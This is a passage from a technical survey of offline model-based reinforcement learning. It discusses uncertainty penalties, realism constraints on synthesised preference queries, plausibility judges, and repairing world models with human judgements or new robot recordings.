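### When a penalty works for another reason

Penalties succeed in offline reinforcement learning, which would be reassuring if they worked by preventing model exploitation. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned world model with the true simulator and keeping everything else the same. With perfect dynamics there is no uncertainty, so every penalty becomes zero. If model errors were the only problem, performance should have stayed the same or improved.

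MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, scored much lower on most of the nine sets of recordings, and its average score fell from 97 to 39. Its score fell from 113 to 6 on one set with a hopping robot, but hardly changed on two of the three sets with a running robot. The result applies to all methods of this type, because they follow the same procedure without their penalties.

The cause is how these agents learn values. An agent updates its estimate of a state's value by adding the reward for the next step to its current estimate for the state that step leads to. Researchers keep rollouts short to limit the build-up of errors, so some states can be reached only at the last step of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The agent uses its estimates for these states to update others, but it never takes a step from them, so it never corrects those estimates.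 If an estimate is too high, the error spreads to earlier states, and the agent heads for the overvalued state.

Sims and colleagues showed in a simple two-dimensional environment that correcting the values of edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of all the states sampled, was enough to restore learning. On the standard tests, the rewards sampled in the learned model never exceeded the true ones, so false rewards could not explain the runaway values. Penalties had helped largely by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high where edge-of-reach states lie. Sims and colleagues propose training several value estimates and using the lowest, a method that averaged 94 with the learned model and 96 with the true one. They add that the world models for these tests are very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere.

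This failure does not affect ReQueST's queries, because ReQueST adds up scores over a clip of fixed length and does not estimate value beyond the last step. Sim-OPRL is more exposed. It trains policies before it generates queries, and for the running robot it used the kind of learning method that Sims and colleagues examined. If those policies learn from short rollouts, some could learn to seek edge-of-reach states whose value is overestimated, and their queries would then show behaviour that no reward model favours.

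The lesson about evidence does carry over. A penalty might improve query synthesis by keeping clips close to recorded scenes, which people find easier to read, rather than by removing impossible queries. That benefit would fade as the world model improved and its uncertainty shrank, even if the remaining clips were still hard to follow. Counting impossible and unreadable clips separately, with and without the penalty, would show which effect is responsible.

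### The case for less pessimism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether penalties should be the default. Their first example is a slot machine with two levers. The recordings show only the first lever, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always pulls the first lever, however good the second one is. Their alternative is to train an agent to do well on average across many models that fit the recordings. This agent tries the second lever briefly and then keeps to the better one. It loses a little reward if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

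Experiments on simulated robots extended the idea with an ensemble of 100 world models and tested uncertainty penalties of different strengths. At a penalty strength of λ = 1, a step with average uncertainty loses one point of reward.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first benchmark (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, second benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
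| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties usually hurt performance, but there are exceptions that the averages don't show. On one set of recordings with a hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The method without penalties also scored lower overall than the best pessimistic methods, with 80.1 against 83.6 on the first benchmark. It did best with poor or varied recordings and worst with narrow ones. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical, and their results count only against using heavy pessimism everywhere.

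Asking a new question about simulated outcomes is like pulling the slot machine's second lever, but it is safer and gives less information. Pulling the lever shows what it pays, whereas a preference between imagined outcomes shows only which one the rater likes better. A doctor can confirm that a dead patient is worse than a living one without knowing whether the imagined treatment would have killed anybody. Preferences can therefore reduce uncertainty about rewards but not about transitions, so exploring through queries is less useful than pulling the lever when the unknown is what an action does.

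Ni and colleagues ended a rollout when uncertainty rose above the highest level found in the recordings, rather than penalizing uncertainty. Many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps before reaching that limit. A stricter limit gave much worse results. When rollouts stopped at a level that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average on the first benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

Queries could use the same kind of cut. A clip of a car heading for a cliff would stop when the world model became unreliable, and the rater would still see the approach. Unlike HALT, the cut adds no penalty, so the search has less reason to avoid the cliff altogether. But the reason for preferring long rollouts does not apply to queries. Long rollouts help an agent because it relies less on the doubtful value estimate at the end of each one. A query has no such estimate, so extra steps only give errors more time to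 build up.

### Separate prices for queries and actions

A system can be more pessimistic in some steps than in others. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) trains one policy to explore the world model optimistically and a second, pessimistic policy to act. The system recalculates the rewards in the first policy's rollouts with the uncertainty penalty before the second policy learns from them. Query synthesis could similarly penalize uncertainty lightly when choosing questions and heavily when the agent plans, because a bad plan can wreck a car, while a bad question wastes a few minutes and may produce a wrong label.

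If the uncertainty penalty is higher for queries than for plans, ReQueST's high-reward queries may also fail to show raters what the agent will do. Suppose the reward model mistakenly predicts 20 for a shortcut with an uncertainty of 4, and the best ordinary route earns 10 with no uncertainty. An agent that plans with λ = 2 gives the shortcut a score of 12 and takes it. A query optimiser with λ = 3 gives the shortcut a score of 8 and shows the rater the ordinary route instead, so the rater approves of behaviour that the agent will not follow. Sim-OPRL avoids this mismatch by using the same λ_T for its queries and its final policy, but its experiments did not test whether a lower penalty for queries would work better.

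## How far do realism constraints go, and what do they cost?

An uncertainty penalty keeps the search away from places where the world model may be wrong. A designer can also restrict the queries directly, with rules that range from mildly preferring likely trajectories to allowing only recorded ones. Stricter rules let through fewer impossible queries, but they also exclude more of the unusual behaviour that designers use query synthesis to ask about.

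### A likelihood from the same model

The mildest constraint is ReQueST's likelihood term, λ log p(τ), which penalizes trajectories that depart from the world model's predictions, like the flying stick. When the model is wrong, the term can favor an impossible outcome over the true one. Suppose a car reaches a solid barrier, and the world model, having learned from recordings of similar-looking open gates, assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving through and 0.1 to stopping. The likelihood term is then λ log 0.9 = −0.1λ for driving through and λ log 0.1 = −2.3λ for stopping. Raising λ increases the impossible outcome's advantage, which is 2.2λ.

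A high likelihood can also make a query dull. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 50 tosses is 50 heads. Yet a typical sequence has about 30 heads, and all 50 tosses land heads only about once in 120 billion attempts. Maximising likelihood favours this kind of sequence, in which the most predictable thing happens at every step.

In ReQueST the optimiser also chooses the actions, and the formula does not penalise unlikely ones, so the optimiser can raise the likelihood by picking actions with predictable results. Suppose the world model predicts a car's next position with a standard deviation of 0.01 when the car is parked and 0.1 when it is moving. The highest log density of a Gaussian is −log σ plus a constant, so each parked step scores log 10 ≈ 2.3 more than a moving one, or 115 more over 50 steps. With λ at 1, a clip of a moving car would need an acquisition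 score 115 points higher to be chosen.

These numbers are invented, but Reddy and colleagues' digit test has the same property. Their likelihood for a picture depends only on its code, a list of eight numbers, and is highest when all eight are zero, so a large enough λ would make every query the same picture. They used small values of λ, 0.1 for the uncertainty queries and 0.01 for the novelty queries.

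### Searching among plausible frames

Systems that work with images usually search in a latent space, which consists of the short codes that the encoder produces. A Car Racing frame has 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), and its code has 32. An optimiser that changes pixels directly might raise its score with patterns that look like noise to a person. If it changes the code instead, every frame comes from a decoder that has learned to draw roads, grass and cars. Reddy and colleagues point out that this keeps queries somewhat realistic even when λ is zero.

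This protection applies to one frame at a time. Two codes can each produce a perfect picture even if they show the car on different bends. Latent search therefore reduces unreadable frames but does not stop impossible transitions. It doesn't guarantee readable frames either, because the decoder produces an image for any code, including codes unlike any in its training data. In Car Racing, latent search with a high λ still produced queries that people could not have followed.

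The optimiser may also exploit information the rater cannot see. The Car Racing reward model receives both the frame's code and the world model's memory, 256 numbers that summarise what came before. Two clips could look the same but differ in this memory, and the reward models could disagree about them because of that difference. This risk follows from the design, but the experiments did not measure it.

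Shooting does remove the impossible jumps. What remains are the world model's own errors, which accumulate as the clip gets longer.

### Short rollouts from real states

If a clip starts from a recorded frame, at least its first state is possible. Stopping early limits how much error can build up after that. When each prediction overlaps with the truth by 99%, a 10-step clip still overlaps by at least 90%, compared with 61% for 50 steps. The safe horizon for ranking policies is also a reason to keep rollouts short.

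Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, applied this idea to a large video world model with about 5 billion parameters. The robot policies they train inside it turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They warn of hallucinated success, such as a grasp that works in the video but fails on the real robot.

They compared generated videos with 200 recordings that were not in the world model's training data. The average perceptual difference from the real frames was 0.047 over 128 frames, 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512.

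To slow this drift, the world model always receives the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones. During training, the researchers also add a little noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to handle errors in its own output. In a test on 24 recordings, they measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real frames. Over 512 frames, the distance was 37 for the full model, 45 without the noise and 74 without the first frame.

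Many attempts succeed or fail in a brief moment, such as when the gripper closes, so Jiang and colleagues also start some rollouts from real frames recorded shortly before that moment. A rollout from the start of the episode has to predict everything before it, and the accumulated errors may turn a failure into a success. For each task, they pick a fixed time based on when the original policy usually gets into trouble, and give the world model the first frame of the episode and the four frames leading up to that time.

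Finally, they update the world model once during training. The improved policy acts differently from the one in the recordings, so they record 1,000 of its attempts and train the world model further on them.

The table shows average success on two groups of simulated LIBERO tasks when the researchers removed one measure at a time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy before this training | 50.0% |
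| No update, 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| No update, 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| With the update, all rollouts from the start of the episode | 79.7% |
| Complete system | 82.5% |

Starting near decisive moments added 2.8 percentage points, and replacing 1,000 recordings of the original policy with 1,000 of the improved one added 5 percentage points. Removing either measure left most of the improvement intact, so the choice of starting point helped but was not essential.

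It also did not prevent the world model from becoming too optimistic. Before the update, the success rate in imagination could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The two agreed better after the update.

Across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, the complete WoVR system raised success from 40.5% to 69.5%. With the same budget of 2,500 attempts per group, WMPO reached 50.9%, and training directly in the LIBERO simulator reached 44.6%. On the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO brought no improvement. Starting from a policy that already succeeded 88.1% of the time, WoVR reached 96.0% and WMPO reached 92.4%.

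Jiang and colleagues then tested the policies on two real robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90, compared with 58 for WMPO. On a less precise Piper arm, they rose from 14 to 26, compared with 17 for WMPO. These trials compared complete systems, so they do not show how much the starting points contributed. Jiang and colleagues add that they have no theory of how hallucinations affect the policy, and that much longer tasks and mobile robots remain largely untested.

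An automatic success detector supplied the rewards in all of these experiments, but the same idea could work for queries to people. For example, a clip could begin with a recorded frame of a robot holding a cup, just before the gripper opens, and show the rater only the few seconds that matter.

However, somebody must have recorded a state close to the one in question. In Reddy and colleagues' map test, a 50-step clip from the training corner would cover at most about a third of the distance to the opposite corner and end well short of the trap. Short clips also leave out late consequences. If a clip ends as a car pulls into another lane, the rater cannot see whether the driver behind has to brake hard.

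Short rollouts do not prevent errors in the first prediction, and decisive moments are often hard to predict. *WorldPhy* used an automatic judge to compare 13 video generators. All 13 scored lowest on the two criteria that cover contact between objects and how objects move and support each other. A clip that starts just before a grasp avoids accumulated drift, but the model must still predict the contact correctly.

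### Recordings only

The strictest rule is to show raters only events that happened. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replay pairs of short segments from a fixed set of recordings. They train an ensemble of reward models and look for pairs on which the models disagree. They measure disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that score the first segment higher, so it peaks at 0.25 when the models are evenly split. Choosing queries this way did better than the alternatives they tested.

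Every query is possible because it shows something the robot has already done. The method also trains the final policy on the recordings, so it never needs an accurate simulator.

Comparing recorded segments can still teach behaviour that no recording shows in full. In one example, the recordings show a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. The rater wants it to keep circling the maze counter-clockwise, but no segment contains a complete lap. The rater prefers segments in which the robot moves counter-clockwise, the reward model learns which positions and velocities are good, and the policy combines pieces of different recordings to circle the maze continuously.

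This works because the reward model scores each state separately and the recordings cover the states along the lap. It would fail if the rater cared about something the pieces do not contain, such as whether the robot visited one room before another, or if part of the lap went through a corridor that appears in no recording. The loss is therefore smaller than it first seems when ordinary movements cover the relevant states, but it is total when the question is about an accident that is missing from the recordings because everyone has avoided it.

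Shin and colleagues found that on many standard sets of recordings, a policy trained with every reward set to zero or to the same constant did about as well as one trained with the true rewards, or better. A good score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that such a method learned anything from the raters' answers. Shin and colleagues instead selected tasks where training with a constant reward works badly, and designed some new ones.

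If the agent later plans with a learned world model, using recorded queries also leaves that model's errors in place. Pace and colleagues prove a bound for this case too, and again more preferences cannot reduce the loss that comes from the world model. Asking about the most uncertain recorded pairs can reduce the number of questions, but in the hardest problems it may do no better than asking about random pairs. In Pace and colleagues' sepsis simulation, using only recordings nearly tripled the number of preferences needed compared with Sim-OPRL.

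### An outside judge

A plausibility judge is a separate model that scores how believable a clip is. Unlike the likelihood term, it can use information that the world model has not learned. *WorldPhy*'s judge began as a general vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, so its training data included much more than recordings of robots. It may give a low score to a clip in which a gripper lifts an object without touching it, even if the world model predicts that outcome.

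The researchers collected more than 12,000 yes-or-no ratings from people and kept 1,400 for testing. The judge agreed with 73.7% of these, where guessing would give about 50%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with 71.1%. The judge's total physics score correlated with the human total at 0.62, compared with 0.43 for the best existing video judge.

In another test, people compared two videos of the same task. The judge chose the one they preferred in 39 of 50 pairs from video generators it had trained on and in 38 of 50 pairs from other generators. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, but the judge seems to work on unfamiliar generators too. Its accuracy was 79% on whether joints and connections behave properly, 70% on contact and 66% on support and motion, so it was weakest on the two kinds of error most common in the generated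 videos.

Other judges have been tested mainly on real video. *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained its judge on about 235,000 pairs of robot videos that GPT-4o scored. The judge agreed with five human experts 85.3% of the time overall and 79.1% of the time on physical realism, its weakest area. But the 300 test videos were recordings of real robots, where objects do not pass through each other.

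*ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such accuracy carries over. It tested inverse dynamics models, which infer the robot's actions from a video. If the inferred actions differ from the commands, the video is probably wrong. This comparison could catch mismatches that a rater who sees only the video would miss.

For real videos, the best of four tools distinguished the true commands from altered ones 86.1% of the time. When it had to pick which of two generated videos followed the commands better, it was right 70.0% of the time. The other three scored between 52% and 58%, close to guessing. The tests used about 31,600 and 13,300 pairs, so chance cannot explain the drop, but the second task may simply be harder.

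Hong and colleagues then trained their own judge on 506,300 pairs. When trained only on real videos with true and altered commands, it scored 91.6% on real video and 71.8% on generated video. Adding pairs of generated videos to the training data raised its score on generated video to 88.6%. A judge for synthesised queries should therefore train on generated clips. These scores measure agreement with automatic labels, which came from the altered commands and from comparisons with recordings, not agreement with people.

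### When the optimiser searches for the judge's mistakes

A judge that is useful for checking clips can still be a poor target for optimisation. Hong and colleagues used several judges as rewards to train a video generator further. They scored how closely the robot's path in the generated videos matched its path in the real ones, with higher scores being better. The best inverse dynamics model is meant to reward this match, but training with it lowered the score from 14.8 to 13.2, and picture quality also fell.

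Training with a vision-language model that rewarded physical consistency did no better. When a different vision-language model scored the results by the same criteria, the average fell from 4.00 to 3.86 out of 5, slightly more than the standard deviation between runs (0.10 before training and 0.12 after). Training with Hong and colleagues' own judge raised the path score to 16.4 but did not improve physical consistency, which the judge had not been trained to assess.

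Scoring the final results with a model that did not label the judge's training data is a useful precaution. Peng and colleagues optimised a video generator against their judge, and the generator's score for physical realism rose from 5.1 to 5.9 out of 10. GPT-4o gave those scores and had also labelled the judge's training data, so the improvement may come partly from videos that GPT-4o mistakenly rates as realistic.

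*WorldPhy* leaves the use of its judge in training to future work, so nobody has shown how well the judge works under optimisation. Even if it only filters finished queries, it could discard many good ones. As a rough illustration, suppose a judge is right 74% of the time about both possible and impossible clips, and 20 out of 100 randomly generated clips are impossible. It accepts about 59 of the 80 possible clips and 5 of the 20 impossible ones. This cuts the impossible share from 20% to 8% but discards about 21 good queries.

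Suppose an optimiser ranks the clips by how informative they seem, and the top ten are all impossible. If the designer takes the highest-ranked clip that the judge accepts, the chance that it is one of those ten is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95%. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, whereas near-copies of a clip would tend to pass or fail together. Still, it shows why the judge's accuracy on ordinary clips can be a poor guide to the quality of the queries that raters see.

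Putting the judge's score into the search objective is riskier still, because the optimiser can then adjust a clip until the judge accepts it. The same could happen with a score like HaWMPO's, which reduces the reward for doubtful video, if it were part of a query optimiser's objective. Keeping the judge out of the objective and having a person check a sample of the accepted clips would make the judge's failures easier to find.

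The constraints can be combined, since they miss different things. The table lists them roughly from loosest to strictest, except for the outside judge, which comes last because its strictness depends on the chosen threshold.

| Constraint | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs in information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood penalty | Large departures from the world model's predictions | Impossible events to which the model gives a high probability | Surprising behaviour, if λ is large |
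| Latent-space search | Many unreadable frames | Impossible transitions between good frames | Scenes that the decoder cannot draw |
| Shooting | Jumps that the world model rules out | Errors in the world model | States that no sequence of actions in the clip can reach |
| Short rollouts from real states | Invented starting states and much of the accumulated drift | Errors in the first few steps, and misplaced objects that were out of view | Situations far from any recording, and late consequences |
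| Recorded queries only | All impossible queries | Errors in a world model that the agent later uses for planning | Everything that nobody has recorded |
| Plausibility judge | Some violations that the world model cannot detect | Subtle contact errors, and clips that exploit the judge's mistakes | Strange but possible behaviour that the judge rejects |

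## Can judgements of realism repair the world model?

Penalties and realism constraints keep queries away from a world model's errors but don't correct them. A rater who sees a car drive through a barrier has found one of those errors, and a system can use that judgement to correct the model. Alternatively, somebody can carry out the same actions in the real environment and add the recording to the training data. Experiments with real robots support adding new recordings, while the evidence for using judgements comes mostly from small simulated puzzles.

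### A preference that trains the dynamics

*RENEW* adapts the comparisons that normally train reward models. The rater picks the more realistic of two trajectories instead of the better one, and the trajectory's log-likelihood under the world model takes the place of its reward:

ℓ(τ) = Σ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

P(A more realistic than B) = exp ℓ(A) / (exp ℓ(A) + exp ℓ(B))

T̂ is the probability that the world model assigns to the next state. Training adjusts the world model until these probabilities fit the rater's choices, so each label changes the predicted dynamics directly.

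In the experiments, each trajectory is a single transition, so the formula reduces to p_A / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two next states. For the world model that gives a probability of 0.9 to driving through the barrier and 0.1 to stopping, the predicted probability that the rater will call stopping more realistic is 0.1. If the rater does so, the loss is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3, and training makes stopping more likely relative to driving through.

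To choose its questions, the algorithm trains an ensemble of three world models. It picks starting states from the recordings, favouring each in proportion to how much the ensemble disagrees about it, and then picks actions at random. The world model generates two or more possible next states, and the rater chooses the most realistic one. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the disagreement again and moves on to states where it is still high. It never trains on the recordings themselves, so it could repair a model whose original training data is secret or too large to reuse.

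### A million labels, or 1,600

Learning a world model from preferences alone takes a large number of comparisons. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a model trained on a million preferences had a prediction error of 0.018, compared with 0.020 for one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The two methods also performed about equally well in the number game 2048, while preferences gave much better results on a sliding-tile puzzle. It makes sense that so many preferences are needed, since a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information and an observed transition shows the whole next state. At five seconds per comparison, a million would take almost 1,400 hours.

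Repairing an existing model takes far fewer preferences. For mazes of four sizes, the researchers trained each ensemble member on 500 recorded transitions and then repaired the model with 1,600 preferences, or just over two hours' work at the same speed. The table shows the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze | Before repair | Untargeted questions | Targeted questions |
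|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Targeting helped at every maze size, though the margins of error overlap for the two larger mazes. In a separate test on Sokoban with 100,000 preferences, targeted questions cut a pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.026, while untargeted ones raised it to 0.043. *RENEW* suggests that untargeted questions overwrite predictions that were already correct.

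Targeting does not always help. On two simple control tasks with continuous motion, a car on a hill and a swinging two-part arm, untargeted questions did better when each question offered two candidates. With eight candidates and far fewer training steps, targeting did better on the arm. Continuous motion is harder for the method because the candidates come from the same bell curve and often look nearly alike. The ensemble's disagreement also predicts error less reliably there. Real cars and robot arms move continuously, so these results may be more relevant to them than the maze results are.

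### What the oracle knew

A program supplied every label by measuring which candidate was closer to the true next state, so it used the information that the world model lacked. *RENEW* acknowledges that this makes the method a weaker form of ordinary supervised learning. The paper does not compare the 1,600 preferences with a small number of new transitions from the same uncertain states, which might have repaired the maze model with less effort.

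Raters' mistakes would lead the repaired model to give impossible events some probability. Suppose raters repeatedly compare a car stopping at a solid barrier with the car driving through it, and choose stopping 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when p_A / (p_A + p_B) is 0.8, where p_A and p_B are the model's probabilities of stopping and driving through. If those are the only two outcomes, the repaired model gives the car a 20% chance of passing through the barrier. In a reward model, the same noise would only narrow the gap between the two outcomes' scores.

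Both candidates can also be wrong. If the car passes through the barrier in one and flies over it in the other, the rater can only choose the less absurd one, and training makes that outcome more likely relative to the other.

The closest experiment with people is *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023). The researchers generated five continuations for each of 500 recorded traffic scenes and asked people to pick the most realistic. If none looked realistic, the recorded continuation counted as the winner. The researchers used the answers to train a reward model for realism, and used that model to improve the simulator. In a setting meant to prevent collisions, the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27% to 5%. However, when the simulator steered vehicles towards set destinations, their acceleration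 patterns moved further from those of real traffic.

That experiment shows that people's judgements of realism can improve a simulator. However, fixed equations moved the vehicles, so the judgements corrected the simulated drivers' behaviour and not the physics. The remedy also needs a recording of what really happened, and no such recording exists for a query about hypothetical behaviour.

An automatic judge could replace the rater. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* alters recorded robot actions, generates several videos for each altered sequence and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One score measures whether the video follows the actions and another whether it is physically plausible, and neither rewards success at the task. A separate plausibility score seems useful, because Hong and colleagues trained a generator against their judge of picture quality and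 action-following, and the generator's physical consistency changed little.

Accuracy also does not measure exploitation. A 10×10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so 97.2% accuracy leaves up to 11 wrong transitions, down from about 50. If one of these lets the agent move through a wall on a short route to the goal, a planner can still use it. *RENEW* did not run a planner in the repaired models to check whether it would find such an error, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* rules out a general guarantee that it would not.

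The single-step format also limits which errors the questions can find. Each question starts from a recorded state and covers one random action, whereas an optimised query may go wrong thirty steps later, in a state that was never recorded. Longer comparisons could reach such states, but the researchers avoided them because accumulated errors would make the labels noisy.

### Errors on which the models agree

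This kind of repair misses shared mistakes for two reasons. First, the algorithm seldom selects them for judgement. In the earlier barrier example, sampling in proportion to the spread of the models' predictions would choose the case with missing data about 36 times as often as the shared mistake, although the shared mistake was four times as large.

The other reason is that a confidently wrong model rarely generates the correct outcome. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to driving through the barrier, two random samples differ 18% of the time. At 0.999, they differ only once in 500 questions. When they match, the rater almost always sees the same impossible outcome twice and has nothing to choose between. *RENEW* discards such ties, and keeping them would not help, because two identical candidates always have equal likelihood and produce no gradient. The correction would be largest for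 a confident error, but such an error rarely produces a pair that the rater can use to correct it.

For the same reason, falling disagreement between the models is weak evidence of repair. They can become more alike while all of them still let the car through.

### Recording what really happens

A real rollout can expose a mistake the models share, because the barrier stops the car whatever they predict. Several robotics systems now alternate between training a policy inside a world model and correcting the world model with recordings of that policy.

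Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, built one for a robot arm. Their world model predicts both the video and whether the task has succeeded. They first trained it on 35,000 simulated attempts, then adapted it to each new task with roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses. Next they trained the policy inside the world model, ran the improved policy on the real robot, added those attempts to the data and repeated both training steps.

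The policy exploited the world model after the first round. In a task of pushing a cube into a dustpan, it learned to move in front of the cube because the world model mispredicted what would happen next. The new recordings included such movements, and the policy trained in the corrected model pushed more precisely. The table gives the number of successes in 30 real trials.

| Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
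|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Push the cube into the dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The second round added eight successes in 60 trials, which could be due to chance. It also increased the amount of data, so the trials do not show whether the new recordings helped because they came from the improved policy or because there was more data.

Near misses seem to be especially valuable training data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the generated video showed the correct outcome 90 to 92% of the time when near misses were included and 54 to 66% of the time when they were left out. A world model trained only on successes has little basis for predicting that a slightly misplaced gripper will miss.

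*VLAW* measured the effect on hallucinated success. The researchers replayed recorded actions in the world model for 50 clips in which the robot touched something. A world model trained further on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it showed only one as a success. It also became slightly more pessimistic, showing four of the 30 real successes as failures, up from two. Two rounds of this procedure raised the policy's success rate by 39 percentage points, about 12 more than when the researchers used only real successes, without imagined ones. Each round required 50 real attempts for each of five kinds of task, and somebody had to reset the scene and record the outcome every time.

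Training a model on new recordings does not always stop an optimiser from exploiting it. Agrawal and colleagues let a gradient-based planner choose actions in the world model, ran those actions in the true simulator and trained the model on the results. Success rose from 68% to 88% in a maze, but stayed at 76% on a block-pushing task and at 80% on the Wall task. The gap between predicted and true distance to the goal did not shrink.

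They attribute this to the shape of the score that the planner maximizes, which has many false peaks that extra data did not remove. They instead make small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, and train the model to still predict the recorded outcome. This smoothed the score and raised success to 98%, 92% and 96% on the three tasks without any new recordings. ReQueST also uses gradients, so it might need such training in addition to new data.

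### Choosing between judgement and recording

New recordings require that somebody can safely carry out the actions. Judgements require that a rater knows what should have happened.

| Error in the world model | Can somebody run it safely? | Can a rater judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| A gripper lifts a cup it barely touched | Usually | Only if the contact is visible |
| A car drives through a concrete barrier | No | Yes |
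| A block appears in the wrong place out of view | Yes | No |
| A patient recovers after two drugs that nobody combines | No | Only if medical knowledge covers the combination |

For most tabletop robot manipulation, recordings are the better choice, since a failed grasp does little harm and shows exactly what the world model got wrong. Judgements, like query synthesis, are most useful for dangerous events with an obvious outcome. In the medical example, both methods may fail, and the system should treat the world model's prediction as unknown.

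### Asking about realism and reward together

A rater already watching synthesised clips could supply both kinds of label, though none of these systems has tried it. The interface would have to ask for each label separately, because in the maze example the more useful route is the impossible one. The two can diverge widely in other settings too. *WorldPhy*'s automatic judge scored one video generator slightly higher than another on following instructions (0.89 against 0.87 out of 1) but much lower on physics (3.2 against 4.6 out of 6).

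The system could use disagreement among the world models to choose which question to ask. When the world models agree but the reward models disagree, as on the gravel track in the earlier example, it would ask how good the behaviour is. When the world models disagree, as on the unrecorded ground, it would ask what would really happen, so a trajectory that makes a bad reward query can still make a good realism query.

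Raters judging reward clips would still need a button for "this could not happen", because an optimiser can find shared mistakes that the disagreement score misses. Pressing it would mark the moment of the error. The system could then show the state just before the error, the action and several possible next states, including some to which the world model assigns low probability. The rater would choose one or reject them all. If the rater rejected them all, the system would add the situation to a list of those to record, if recording it is safe.

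After each repair, the system would have to rerun the old queries, since the same actions may now lead to different states. A reward label for a single state remains valid if the rater judged only that state, but a label for a whole clip applies to behaviour that the repaired model may no longer produce. If the repair also changes the encoder, the system must re-encode every labelled frame and retrain the reward model, because the same frame now has a different code.
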